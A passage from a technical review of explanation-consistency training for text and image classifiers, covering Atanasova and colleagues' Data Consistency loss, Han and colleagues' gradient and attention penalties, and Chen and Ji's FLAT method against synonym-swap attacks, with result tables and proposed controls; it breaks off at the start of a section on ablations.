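The scores became steadier by the largest proportion on MultiRC, then FEVER, then Movies, and the gains in rationale F1 follow the same order. The gain in label F1, however, was by far the largest on Movies, where stability improved least. Three datasets are too few to establish a relationship, but these results give little reason to think that more stable rationales caused the better labels on Movies. Atanasova and colleagues name MultiRC and Movies as the datasets with the largest gains in stability and in agreement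 with human rationales, but in their tables Movies has the smallest gain in both.

### Two losses that don't compare inputs

Atanasova and colleagues tested two other losses on the same model. Both concern the quality of an explanation for a single document, so they help separate the effect of consistency from that of adding any extra loss.

The Faithfulness loss rewards a rationale that supports the prediction on its own. The model draws a random set of sentences, choosing high-scoring ones more often. It then predicts the label twice, once from only the chosen sentences and once from only the remaining ones. The reward rises when the chosen sentences give the original label, falls when the remaining ones also give it, and falls as the share of chosen sentences moves away from a target. That target, which the paper calls λ, was half of all sentences. This λ is different from the λ that weights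 a consistency penalty.

One FEVER claim is that Zoey Deutch did not play Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Without the Faithfulness loss, the model correctly refuted the claim but selected a sentence saying only that Deutch is an American actress. With the loss, it selected the sentence that names the role.

To measure the effect, Atanasova and colleagues checked how often the label survived when the model received only part of the document.

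| Label unchanged, % | Selected sentences only | Unselected sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, no extra loss | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| FEVER, Faithfulness | 97.4 | 83.6 |
| MultiRC, no extra loss | 81.7 | 69.2 |
| MultiRC, Faithfulness | 82.3 | 67.0 |
| Movies, no extra loss | 94.8 | 92.2 |
| Movies, Faithfulness | 96.6 | 91.3 |

On FEVER, the model trained without an extra loss had a high rationale F1 of 93.9, but it kept its label no more often when it received the sentences it had selected than when it received the rest of the document. This is partly because several sentences may support the same verdict, and partly because the model can guess from the claim. Atanasova and colleagues don't report the same check for the model trained with Data Consistency, so it is unclear whether its steadier rationales contain the evidence that its labels depend on.

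The Confidence Indication loss links the sentence scores to the model's confidence in its label. A small extra layer predicts that confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores, and the loss is the size of its error. With this loss, the average gap between label confidence and the top sentence's score on Movies fell from 0.12 to 0.05. In one review, the models with and without the loss selected the same sentence of praise, but one labelled the review positive and the other negative, each with 99% confidence.

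On Movies, label F1 rose to 89.1 with the Faithfulness loss, 89.9 with Confidence Indication and 90.0 with Data Consistency. Since three quite different losses produced nearly the same gain, the cause is probably something they share, such as a general regularising effect on a model with only 1,600 training reviews. Data Consistency does stand out on MultiRC, where it raised the share of items with both the label and the rationale correct by 3.1 points, while Faithfulness left it unchanged and Confidence Indication added 0.3. On FEVER, those two losses lowered this share, Faithfulness by almost five points. Training with all three losses together gave results close to those of the best single loss on each dataset.

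### Training without human rationales

In every result so far, the model learned which sentences to score highly from human-marked rationales. Atanasova and colleagues also trained versions without these rationales. The table gives the rationale F1 of each version.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 56.1 ± 0.4 | 34.8 ± 7.6 | 50.0 ± 1.8 |
| Data Consistency | 46.9 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 3.2 | 63.8 ± 1.2 |
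| Faithfulness | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 5.2 | 64.6 ± 0.4 |
| Confidence Indication | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 25.4 ± 3.4 | 60.0 ± 1.6 |
| All three | 57.3 ± 0.2 | 37.4 ± 6.4 | 63.6 ± 0.3 |
| Human rationales, no extra loss | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 73.8 ± 0.5 |

Data Consistency lowered rationale F1 by about nine points on FEVER and raised it by about fourteen on Movies. It also raised rationale F1 on MultiRC, but by less than the spread between seeds.

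Data Consistency rewards any stable selection, right or wrong, so it does not teach the model which sentences are evidence. With human rationales, the model already has a good selection, and the penalty can make it somewhat less noisy. Without them, the penalty may strengthen an arbitrary preference or push the model towards giving all sentences the same score. The model may drift towards equal scores even without the penalty, which Atanasova and colleagues attribute to BERT mixing information from all sentences before scoring any of them. If the scores are almost equal, tiny differences decide which sentence ranks highest.

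An arbitrary choice of sentence does more harm on FEVER than on Movies. A FEVER claim has one marked rationale on average, so an arbitrarily chosen sentence is likely to be wrong. A film review has many acceptable sentences, so a model that settles on any strongly worded opinion will often be right. This may explain why the results went in opposite directions, but the experiment doesn't test it. The other two losses also raised the Movies score by ten points or more, so the improvement there isn't specific to consistency.

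Atanasova and colleagues don't report how much masking changed the scores in these versions, so there are two possible explanations for the FEVER result. The penalty may have made the rationales stable but wrong, or it may have failed to stabilise them and disrupted the rest of the training. In either case, a stability penalty can't replace human rationales in this design. Even on Movies, where the penalty helped most, the result was ten points lower than with human rationales.

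### Removing the document

A fact-checking model can sometimes predict the verdict from the wording of the claim alone. In that case, improving the rationale has little effect on the label. To measure this, Atanasova and colleagues took the models trained with human rationales and full documents and tested them on only the claim, or only the question and answer for MultiRC.

| | FEVER F1 | FEVER accuracy | MultiRC F1 | MultiRC accuracy |
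|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 75.6 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| Data Consistency | 68.2 | 75.6 | 54.5 | 61.3 |
| Faithfulness | 73.4 | 73.9 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| Confidence Indication | 73.2 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| No extra loss, with the document | 89.3 | 89.4 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Without any document, the model correctly labelled about three quarters of the FEVER claims. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this explains why better rationales had little effect on FEVER labels. They interpret the lower F1 scores of the models trained with extra losses as a sign that these models rely more on the document. They name Data Consistency and Confidence Indication as promising ways to reduce guessing.

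For Data Consistency on FEVER, this interpretation depends on F1 alone, which fell by 7.4 points while accuracy fell by 0.1. This F1 averages a separate score for each label, so it can fall when a model predicts the rarer label too seldom, even if accuracy stays the same. For example, if 60 of 100 claims are supported and 40 are refuted, a model that correctly classifies 45 of the supported claims and 30 of the refuted ones has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of about 74. A model that predicts "supported" more often, and correctly classifies 58 supported and 17 refuted claims, has the same accuracy but an F1 of about 70.

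The FEVER numbers may also contain an error. An accuracy of 75.6% and an F1 of 68.2 can occur together only if at least about 62% of the test claims have the same label, and even then nearly all the mistakes must fall on the other label. In every other FEVER row, F1 and accuracy are within half a point of each other, as one would expect if the labels were roughly balanced. The 68.2 could therefore be a misprint, though the published version and the thesis both repeat it.

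Accuracy provides clearer evidence. On FEVER, adding the document improves accuracy by nearly the same amount without Data Consistency (13.7 points) as with it (14.1 points). On MultiRC, the improvement is 7.9 points without Data Consistency and 10.9 with it, which is compatible with greater use of the passage. But none of these models were trained on inputs without a document, so their behaviour on such inputs may be partly arbitrary. A better test would be to rewrite the document to contradict the claim and check whether the predicted label changes.

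### Controls that would isolate the effect

The model trained with Data Consistency differs from its baseline in more than the penalty. It processes every training document twice, once with masked words, and learns from both passes. Training on altered text can improve a model even without the penalty. A fair baseline would also train on the masked documents, with the usual losses for labels and rationales but without comparing the two sets of scores. If that baseline matched the penalised model, any improvement would be due to the extra training text.

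A second useful control would replace the explanation-consistency penalty with an output-consistency penalty, which compares the label probabilities for the original and masked text. The labels in this experiment became steadier along with the sentence scores, so only comparing the two penalties could show whether penalising the explanations adds anything.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested only one penalty weight. Label F1 did not fall at that weight, but a heavier penalty might make the rationales more stable and reduce accuracy, while a lighter one might give the same benefits. Their results therefore can't show whether there is a trade-off between stability and accuracy at other weights.

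A more recent result shows that the effect of a fixed penalty weight can depend on the rest of the training. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a model that labels private information in text. Its developers added R-Drop, which runs each example twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off and penalises disagreement between the two outputs. With a weight of 1.0, R-Drop raised F1 by 0.6 points in an intermediate version of the model, measured on seven languages. With the same weight in a later training recipe, measured on twenty languages, it lowered F1 by 0.5 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.8). R-Drop acts on outputs rather than explanations, but these results are a reason not to assume that the gains on FEVER and MultiRC would carry over to a newer model at the same weight.

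### Later work on the same design

No direct replication of the Data Consistency experiment appears to exist as of late 2026. The closest follow-ups kept parts of the method but dropped the comparison between an original text and its masked version.

Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, adopted the idea of training a model to predict labels and rationales jointly, with extra losses for explanation quality. They applied it to FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset whose claims often need several sentences and table cells as evidence. Their model encodes each piece of evidence separately with the claim, links the pieces in a graph, and predicts the label from the part of the graph it selects. None of their losses compares the explanations for two different inputs.

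Si and colleagues' best version without human rationales reached a rationale F1 of 80.1, against 80.5 for the same version with them. Another version reached 85.8 with human rationales. The dataset and scoring differ from those of Atanasova and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the poor rationales Atanasova and colleagues' model gave without human labels are not inevitable. Encoding the evidence separately and making the label depend on the selection may prevent the uniform scores that Atanasova and colleagues suspected in their model. A consistency penalty might work better with such a design, but Si and colleagues did not try one.

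The same group did use a consistency loss a year later, but to make selected words agree with selected sentences. In *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023) trained one explainer to select important words and another to select important sentences from the same evidence. The loss grows when the important words lie outside the important sentences. They froze the fact-checking model first, so the loss could change the explanations but not the model's decisions on the full text.

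They also measured the selections themselves, which Atanasova and colleagues did not do. Their consistency measure is 1 if every selected word lies in a selected sentence, and 0 if selected words are equally dense in selected and unselected sentences. On a dataset of political claims, consistency was 0.26 without the loss and at least 0.52 with it. When the frozen model received only the selected text, its accuracy was 81.3% without the loss and 82.1% with it, compared with 83.1% on the full text. A loss on soft scores can improve the final selections considerably. But this result concerns agreement within one input, and the selections could still change completely after a synonym swap.

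More recent work on explanation losses gives another reason not to generalise from three datasets. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained four language models to direct their attention to human-marked words across 14 tasks. This improved label F1, averaged over three runs, on six to eight of them, depending on the model. Its loss targets attention rather than consistency. But if the benefit of an explanation loss varies this much by task, small gains on FEVER and MultiRC are weak evidence of how Data Consistency would perform elsewhere.

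## Keeping attention and gradients consistent on unlabelled data

*Explanation Consistency Training* (Han, Tu and Li, 2021) compared a penalty on explanations with a penalty on predictions, using images and short biographies. Atanasova and colleagues did not make this comparison. Its explanation penalty needs neither task labels nor human-marked rationales, so a model can also learn from unlabelled inputs.

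### Output consistency on unlabelled inputs

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. An unlabelled input can't contribute to the ordinary task loss, because it has no correct answer to compare the prediction with. It can contribute to an output-consistency penalty, which needs only the predictions for the input x and an altered copy x′. The combined loss is

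**task loss on labelled inputs + α · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² on unlabelled inputs**

where h(x) is the model's output, α is the weight of the penalty, and both terms are averages. The labelled inputs rule out the constant solution, in which every input gets the same prediction.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (VAT; Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known method of this kind. It looks for the change to x, up to length ε, that alters the prediction most, then adjusts the model's weights so that this change alters the prediction less. To find the change, VAT takes a tiny random step away from x, computes the direction in which the prediction would shift fastest from there, and changes x by length ε in that direction. It starts with a random step because the difference from the original prediction is zero at x itself, and so is the gradient of that difference.

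In a demonstration with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, the model's first decision boundary ran through clusters of unlabelled points. The penalty was high there, so training moved the boundary into the gaps between clusters. The model then gave each cluster the label of its few labelled points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, VAT reached an error of 1.36% with only 100 labels, compared with 6.81% for random changes of limited length.

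Words can't change by a small amount, so in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead changed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. This reduced the error on IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the model could otherwise have made them so large that a change of length ε hardly mattered.

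### Replacing the prediction with an explanation

Han and colleagues object that a prediction can stay the same while the reasons for it change. In their example, a picture of a cat keeps its label after a small change, but the gradients before and after highlight different features. They therefore penalize the difference between explanations, using the term ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² with weight λ.

The gradient version, used for images, sets E(x) to the gradient of the predicted class's score, with one number per pixel. The altered image is x′ = x − ε·E(x), a step in the direction that lowers this score fastest. Since the loss now contains a gradient, training has to differentiate twice, which takes more computation.

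The attention version is for text. The model gives each word an attention weight, and the list of weights, which sum to 1, is the explanation. To make x′, Han and colleagues replace a few of the highest-weighted words with other words from the same text.

The hybrid version adds both penalties to the task loss. Han and colleagues compared it with each penalty alone and with ordinary supervised training, keeping everything else the same. They call the output-consistency condition VAT, but in the text experiment it apparently uses their word replacement method instead of changing the embeddings.

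### Do consistent explanations imply consistent outputs?

Han and colleagues argue that explanation consistency "generally implies output consistency", but not the reverse. If so, a penalty on explanations would do everything that a penalty on outputs does, and more. Their argument relies on a condition that must hold for inputs x close to any given x₀:

**‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖**

L is a fixed number for each x₀. When the condition holds, two nearby inputs with identical explanations must have identical outputs. Han and colleagues say the condition holds for any model of the form h(x) = E(x)·x + b, which multiplies each feature by its weight in the explanation and adds the results to a constant b.

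A linear model has this form and violates the condition. Suppose a sentiment model computes h(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ measures praise and x₂ measures complaint. Its gradient is (2, −1) for every input, so the right-hand side of the condition is always zero, whatever the value of L. The left-hand side is not zero for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), because h(1, 1) = 1 and h(1, 0) = 2. Removing the complaint doubles the score without changing the explanation, and it also changes the label if the model answers "positive" above 1.5. The condition still fails when the inputs are closer, since h(1, 0.99) = 1.01.

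Splitting the change in output into two parts shows what the argument misses:

**h(x) − h(x′) = E(x)·(x − x′) + (E(x) − E(x′))·x′**

The penalty reduces only the second part, which comes from the change in explanation. The first part comes from the change in input and remains even when the explanation is constant. For x = (1,1) and x′ = (1,0), the first part is −1 and the second is 0.

The same problem affects attention. A model might give "superb" a weight of 0.7 in "The acting is superb" and give "awful" the same weight in "The acting is awful", even though the two sentences should get opposite predictions.

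*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes a similar condition, which limits how fast the explanation may change as the input's features change. The linear model meets that condition perfectly. Han and colleagues cite this work, but their condition limits how fast the output may change as the explanation changes.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that, for smooth functions with bounded gradients, a gradient explanation becomes informative about the function if it is known to be stable nearby. In the linear example, we can calculate from the gradient (2, −1) exactly how much the score will rise when the complaint disappears. The gradient's stability makes this change in output predictable but doesn't limit its size.

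### What the gradient penalty controls

The gradient version discourages the gradient from changing quickly between nearby inputs, which makes the model closer to linear around each training example. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same penalty on the gradient of the loss in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. After training, the gradient changed more slowly and the model was harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 36.3%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, so a strong penalty of this kind can considerably reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

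The penalty also tends to make gradients smaller. Halving all of a model's scores leaves every predicted class unchanged but halves every gradient, so for a fixed pair of inputs the penalty falls to a quarter. In Han and colleagues' version, the distance from x to x′ is proportional to the gradient, so halving the scores also halves that distance, and in a smooth model the penalty falls to about a sixteenth. The task loss limits this shrinking because it rewards confident predictions on the labelled inputs.

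Han and colleagues' stronger claim, that the penalty bounds the gradient, is false because a linear model has zero penalty however large its gradient is. But neural networks are rarely linear, and *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020) finds that, with two classes, penalties on curvature and on gradient size suppress the same quantity. Han and colleagues also observed much smaller gradients after training with their penalty.

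### Results on images

Han and colleagues tested the gradient version on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They trained each model five times. The table gives the accuracy with 100 labelled images.

| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 68.90 ± 1.97 | 87.74 ± 1.46 |
| Output consistency | 71.89 ± 1.41 | 88.61 ± 0.80 |
| Gradient consistency | 72.37 ± 1.34 | 89.39 ± 1.24 |
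| Hybrid | 72.45 ± 1.58 | 88.97 ± 1.61 |

Gradient consistency did not reduce accuracy compared with supervised training. It was more accurate than output consistency in five of six comparisons across the two datasets and three amounts of labelled data, but always by less than one point. The output-consistency baseline was weak. Its error on MNIST was 11.4%, while Miyato and colleagues reported 1.36% for VAT with the same number of labels. The networks and training details differ, but Han and colleagues say they did little tuning, and a better-tuned baseline might have removed the small advantage.

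Training with only the gradient penalty also lowered the output-consistency loss. Han and colleagues take this as support for their claim that consistent explanations imply consistent outputs. A simpler explanation is that the gradients became smaller. The change in output over a short step is roughly the gradient multiplied by the step, so the output changes less if both shrink.

### Did the explanations become more stable?

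To measure stability, Han and colleagues divided the squared change in the explanation by the squared change in the input:

**C(x) = ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² / ‖x′ − x‖²**

A lower value means a steadier gradient. The gradient version and the hybrid had clearly lower values than supervised training and output consistency at every perturbation size tested. The comparison used one model per method, chosen at random from five.

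This measure depends on the size of the gradients, which the penalty also reduces. The following made-up models have two features, and the distance between x and x′ is 1.

| | Gradient at x | Gradient at x′ | C(x) | Change in direction | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 2 | 0.28 | changes |
| Model A, scores divided by 10 | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.28 | changes |
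| Model B | (8, 3) | (6, 3) | 4 | 0.10 | stays the same |

Dividing model A's scores by ten makes C(x) a hundred times lower, but the top feature still changes. Model B has the highest C(x), yet its top feature stays the same. The lower C(x) that Han and colleagues report therefore doesn't prove that the pixel rankings are steadier, though they may be.

The fifth column avoids the problem by scaling both gradients to length 1 before measuring the distance between them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, based their measure on this distance and searched for the small perturbation that changes the gradient's direction most. For the image classifier ResNet-50, an ordinary penalty on gradient size reduced the measure from 0.61 to 0.11 and raised accuracy from 77% to 84%. Shrinking gradients can therefore accompany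 a real gain in stability, so Han and colleagues' models may also have become more stable.

Mehrpanah and colleagues got almost the same improvement, to 0.10, without a penalty by raising only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Any test of a consistency penalty should therefore include a baseline with a well-chosen learning rate. Otherwise, the penalty may get credit for a gain that ordinary training could provide.

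### Surgeons and physicians

In the text experiment, a model uses a short biography to predict whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues built the dataset to encourage a gender shortcut in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). More than 80% of the surgeons were already men, and the researchers kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians. A model can therefore do well by treating "he" as evidence for surgeon and "she" as evidence for physician.

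With all 17,629 training labels, a simple attention model reached 96.3% accuracy and put 51.4% of its attention on gender words. When Pruthi and colleagues anonymised those words, accuracy was still 93.8%. The other words are therefore enough to tell the two occupations apart, at least when labels are plentiful.

Han and colleagues used the same kind of model but kept only 100 labels, treating the other 17,529 biographies as unlabelled. They tested each model on 5,037 biographies in their original form and again after replacing gender words with neutral ones, such as "they" for "he" and "she". The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

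| | Original test | Gender-neutral test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 92.64 ± 1.99 | 72.68 ± 3.56 | 19.96 |
| Output consistency | 74.94 ± 2.56 | 74.31 ± 2.72 | 0.63 |
| Attention consistency | 94.00 ± 0.99 | 77.76 ± 3.07 | 16.24 |
| Hybrid | 89.38 ± 2.82 | 79.94 ± 2.48 | 9.44 |

Attention consistency raised accuracy by about five points on the gender-neutral test and 1.4 points on the original one. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the larger gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable but not strong evidence from five runs. The smaller gain could easily be chance. Removing the gender words still lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the model continued to depend on them heavily.

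The hybrid did best on the gender-neutral test, seven points above supervised training, and lost about three points on the original test. Some loss is expected when a model stops using a shortcut that works on the test data. The hybrid's two-point lead over attention consistency on the neutral test is within the variation between runs.

Output consistency almost closed the gap, but mainly because its score on the original test fell by nearly 18 points. On the gender-neutral test, it scored only 1.6 points higher than supervised training. The model had largely stopped benefiting from the gender words without learning much from other words.

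This result doesn't fit Han and colleagues' interpretation of the attention weights. They summed the attention on gender words in one run, found that the output-consistency model most often had the highest total of the four models, and concluded that it overfits to gender. But if its predictions depended heavily on gender words, replacing those words should have lowered its accuracy by far more than 0.6 points. A word's effect in this model is its attention weight multiplied by what its embedding contributes to the decision, so a word can receive a lot of attention but have little effect, or the reverse. When Pruthi and colleagues trained models to hide their use of gender words, for example, the attention on those words fell but their embeddings grew to compensate. The accuracy gap is therefore better evidence of gender reliance than the attention totals.

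### Consistency or the choice of words to replace?

A supervised model puts much of its attention on gender words, so Han and colleagues' edit often removes them. This could reduce the gender bias whichever quantity the penalty compares. The output-consistency condition supports this suspicion, since it used the same edits without comparing attention and had by far the smallest gap between the two tests. Its penalty trains the model to give the same answer without its most-attended words. That would also explain the loss of accuracy, because those words are sometimes good evidence. For example, replacing "surgery" in a surgeon's biography is not a label-preserving edit.

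The attention penalty also pushes the model to spread its attention evenly. In this model, a word's attention weight depends only on its own embedding and on the competition from the other words. Suppose that in "She practises family medicine" the word "she" has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. Replacing "she" with a second "medicine" gives all four words a weight of 1/4, because the new word competes as strongly as each of the other three. The penalty is then (1/4)² + 3 · (1/12)² ≈ 0.083. It would be zero for every such replacement only if all the words had equal weights to begin with.

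Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a related result for standard attention, that an attack can change it less when it has to stay closer to uniform. Gender words make up 6.5% of the biographies' text, so perfectly even attention would give them 6.5% of the weight instead of about half. That would weaken the gender shortcut even though the penalty contains no information about which words are good evidence.

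Training a classifier to spread its attention can reduce bias without comparing inputs. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to detect misogyny and added a reward for more evenly spread attention. They tested how well it separated hateful from harmless sentences that mention women, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score rose from 71.0 to 80.1, and F1 on ordinary test data rose slightly, from 69.6 to 70.9.

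Targeting high-attention words can also help without an explanation penalty. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) hid keywords and trained BERT to reconstruct them from the surrounding text, so that it would rely less on a few words. The classifier's score for recognising product reviews from categories it had not been trained on rose from 80.6 to 83.3 when attention determined the keywords, but was 80.5 when the keywords were random. Adding the masked texts to the training data worked less well than reconstruction, so hiding the words may not be enough without a suitable loss.

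Two more conditions would help separate these explanations of the biography results. One would keep the attention penalty but replace randomly chosen words, which would usually leave the gender words in place. The other would drop the comparison and reward even attention directly. If rewarding even attention matched the 77.76% on the gender-neutral test, consistency would have added nothing to that result.

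Han and colleagues also don't report how much editing changed the text models' attention weights, or how often it changed the top words. The experiment therefore shows how the attention penalty affected accuracy, but not whether it made the text explanations more stable.

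## Giving synonyms equal importance in a text classifier

Han and colleagues swapped a biography's most-attended words for other words from the same text, which often removed the evidence for the label. A synonym swap is a fairer test because it should preserve that evidence. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) introduces a training method based on synonym swaps, feature-level adversarial training (FLAT). Ordinary adversarial training finds edited texts that a classifier gets wrong, then trains it on them with the correct labels. FLAT also penalizes the classifier for giving a word and its substitute different importance.

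### From "clever" to "cinema"

In Chen and Ji's opening example, a classifier correctly labels a film review positive, mainly because of the word "clever". After a synonym swap, it still predicts positive, but the word with the highest attribution is now "cinema", which doesn't indicate quality. A test that checks only the label would miss this problem, which causes an error in a negative review when an attack replaces "dull" with "pesky". The model gives "pesky" less importance than "dull", so "cinema" determines the prediction and the model wrongly labels the review positive.

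A made-up example shows how the two cases are connected. Suppose a model adds up word scores and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. It gives "clever" +3, "cinema" +1, "dull" −3, "pesky" −0.5, and the synonym of "clever" 0. Replacing "clever" with its synonym lowers the positive review's score from 4 to 1, so the label stays positive only because of "cinema". Replacing "dull" with "pesky" raises the negative review's score from −2 to +0.5, so the label flips to positive. In both cases, the model gives an unfamiliar synonym too little weight and has learned to treat "cinema" as praise.

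The shift is a warning only because "cinema" is poor evidence. Chen and Ji use the example as an illustration and don't measure how often a shifted explanation comes before an error on another text.

### One importance score per word

FLAT's penalty is based on word importance scores, which it computes using an earlier method called variational word masks. In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) insert a small network just after the word embeddings to compute an importance score φ between 0 and 1 from each embedding. During training, the model keeps a word with probability φ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. At test time, the model instead multiplies each embedding by its φ.

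An added reward for uncertainty pulls every word's score, φ, towards 0.5, so φ moves close to 1 only if keeping the word helps to predict the label. On Yelp reviews, the most frequent words scored around 0.5, while rare but informative words such as "craveable" scored above 0.8. The masks alone, without any attacked texts, raised accuracy in all 21 combinations of three models and seven datasets, usually by less than one point.

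FLAT trains the masks and the classifier together to minimise

**label loss − β · H + γ · Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|**

The label loss covers both the original and the attacked texts. H is the entropy of the masks, which is highest when every φ is 0.5. The sum runs over each replaced word w and its substitute w′, and β and γ are weights.

The substitutes come from attacks on the model. Chen and Ji first train an ordinary model, attack it by editing its training texts, and collect the edited texts it misclassifies. They then train with the objective above on the original and edited texts, attack the resulting model to get new edits, and repeat the cycle three to five times. Ordinary adversarial training, their main comparison, runs for the same number of rounds.

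Suppose an attack changes "The acting is superb" to "The acting is excellent", and the current scores are φ(superb) = 0.9 and φ(excellent) = 0.6. In training, "superb" reaches the classifier nine times out of ten, but "excellent" only six times out of ten. At test time, "excellent" enters the model at two thirds of the strength of "superb". The scores differ by 0.3, so with γ = 0.001, the value Chen and Ji chose for one of their models, the penalty is 0.0003. If training moves the scores to 0.82 and 0.80, the penalty falls to 0.00002.

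Scores of 0.2 and 0.2 would reduce the penalty to zero, so the label loss, not the penalty, has to make either word important. The penalty is also small. Lowering the model's confidence in the right label from 90% to 89% on a single sentence adds about 0.011 to the label loss, 37 times the penalty for the original gap. At this weight, the penalty can mostly affect scores that make little difference to the label loss.

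As with attention weights, giving two synonyms equal importance does not make the classifier treat them as having the same meaning, because φ only controls how strongly a word enters the classifier. The model has to learn which class the substitute supports from the attacked texts and their correct labels.

### Accuracy and agreement under attack

Chen and Ji tested four models: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM (a small network that reads words in order), BERT, and DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. The models classified sentiment in SST-2 and IMDB, news topics in AG News, and question types in TREC. Chen and Ji attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words with near neighbours in an embedding space designed to bring synonyms together, and PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet. Both attacks are designed to change the prediction, while some others target the explanation.

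The table gives the results on SST-2 with TextFooler.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Rank agreement | Shared top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untreated | 84.40% | 5.05% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, ordinary adversarial training | 82.32% | 12.36% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, FLAT | 84.79% | 17.76% | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| BERT, untreated | 91.32% | 4.72% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| BERT, ordinary adversarial training | 91.38% | 5.60% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
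| BERT, FLAT | 91.54% | 12.41% | 0.44 | 0.64 |

On clean text, the LSTM lost about two points of accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and none with FLAT. FLAT's apparent gain of 0.39 points over the untreated model comes from a difference of seven sentences out of 1,821. On the 872 validation sentences, the untreated model did better, with 85.21% against FLAT's 84.29%. Chen and Ji also chose their settings by accuracy on the test sets, which favours whichever method has more settings to adjust. Across all models, datasets and attacks, FLAT never lowered clean accuracy by more than two points, which suggests that it does little harm.

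FLAT more than tripled the LSTM's accuracy under attack by TextFooler, but the model still misclassified more than four in five sentences. FLAT also gave some protection against attacks not used in training. Against Clare, which uses a language model to propose substitutes, BERT's accuracy was 0.86% with no defense, 1.04% with ordinary adversarial training and 5.29% with FLAT.

The two agreement columns compare a model's word attributions before and after an attack. Chen and Ji computed these attributions with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if all pairs of words keep their order and −1 if all pairs reverse. The LSTM's rise from 0.46 to 0.58 means that the share of pairs that kept their order rose from 73% to 79%. The top-five measure counts a word and its synonym as the same word. *Towards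 Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) supports this choice, finding that some standard measures are too sensitive if they ignore synonyms.

These measures are a stronger test than the one in Atanasova and colleagues' experiment, because FLAT penalises φ, not the attributions. LIME is noisier but gave results in the same direction. BERT's rank agreement on SST-2 rose from 0.14 to 0.21.

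However, the figures don't isolate the "clever" and "cinema" failure, because they include texts on which the attack changed the prediction. The attack changed the untreated BERT's prediction on nearly every text the model had classified correctly. FLAT models change their predictions less often, and this alone may explain some of their better agreement. Reporting agreement only for texts whose predicted label stayed the same would have isolated the failure.

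Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, later asked whether such disagreement comes from the model or from the explanation method. They added random noise to either the word embeddings or the output probabilities that LIME and two SHAP-style methods use. Word rankings changed under embedding noise but not under output noise, so they concluded that the model is probably the main source. The paper doesn't make clear whether each query about a text received its own noise. If all the queries shared the same noise, the output-noise rankings could hardly have changed, because shifting and rescaling all the probabilities in the same way normally leaves the words in the same order.

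### Steadier predictions without steadier explanations

Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but it lowered rank agreement in 12 and left it unchanged in 6. Training on predictions alone therefore doesn't reliably make explanations more consistent. FLAT beat ordinary adversarial training on both measures in every combination.

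The difference is clearest for BERT on AG News, attacked with TextFooler. Ordinary adversarial training and FLAT reached similar accuracy under attack (30.67% and 32.29%), but rank agreement was 0.25 for ordinary training and 0.45 for FLAT, a gap that steadier predictions can't explain. However, the ordinary run also lost more than three points of clean accuracy, which is unusual for BERT in these experiments, so its training may have gone badly.

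Chen and Ji ran each setting only once, and some of the results are erratic. On SST-2, a CNN trained with FLAT on TextFooler edits kept 42.56% accuracy under the PWWS attack, while one trained with FLAT on PWWS edits kept only 14.83%, even though its training matched the attack. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence on their own. The agreement across all 32 combinations is better evidence, though many of the individual margins are tiny.

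### What the ablation separates

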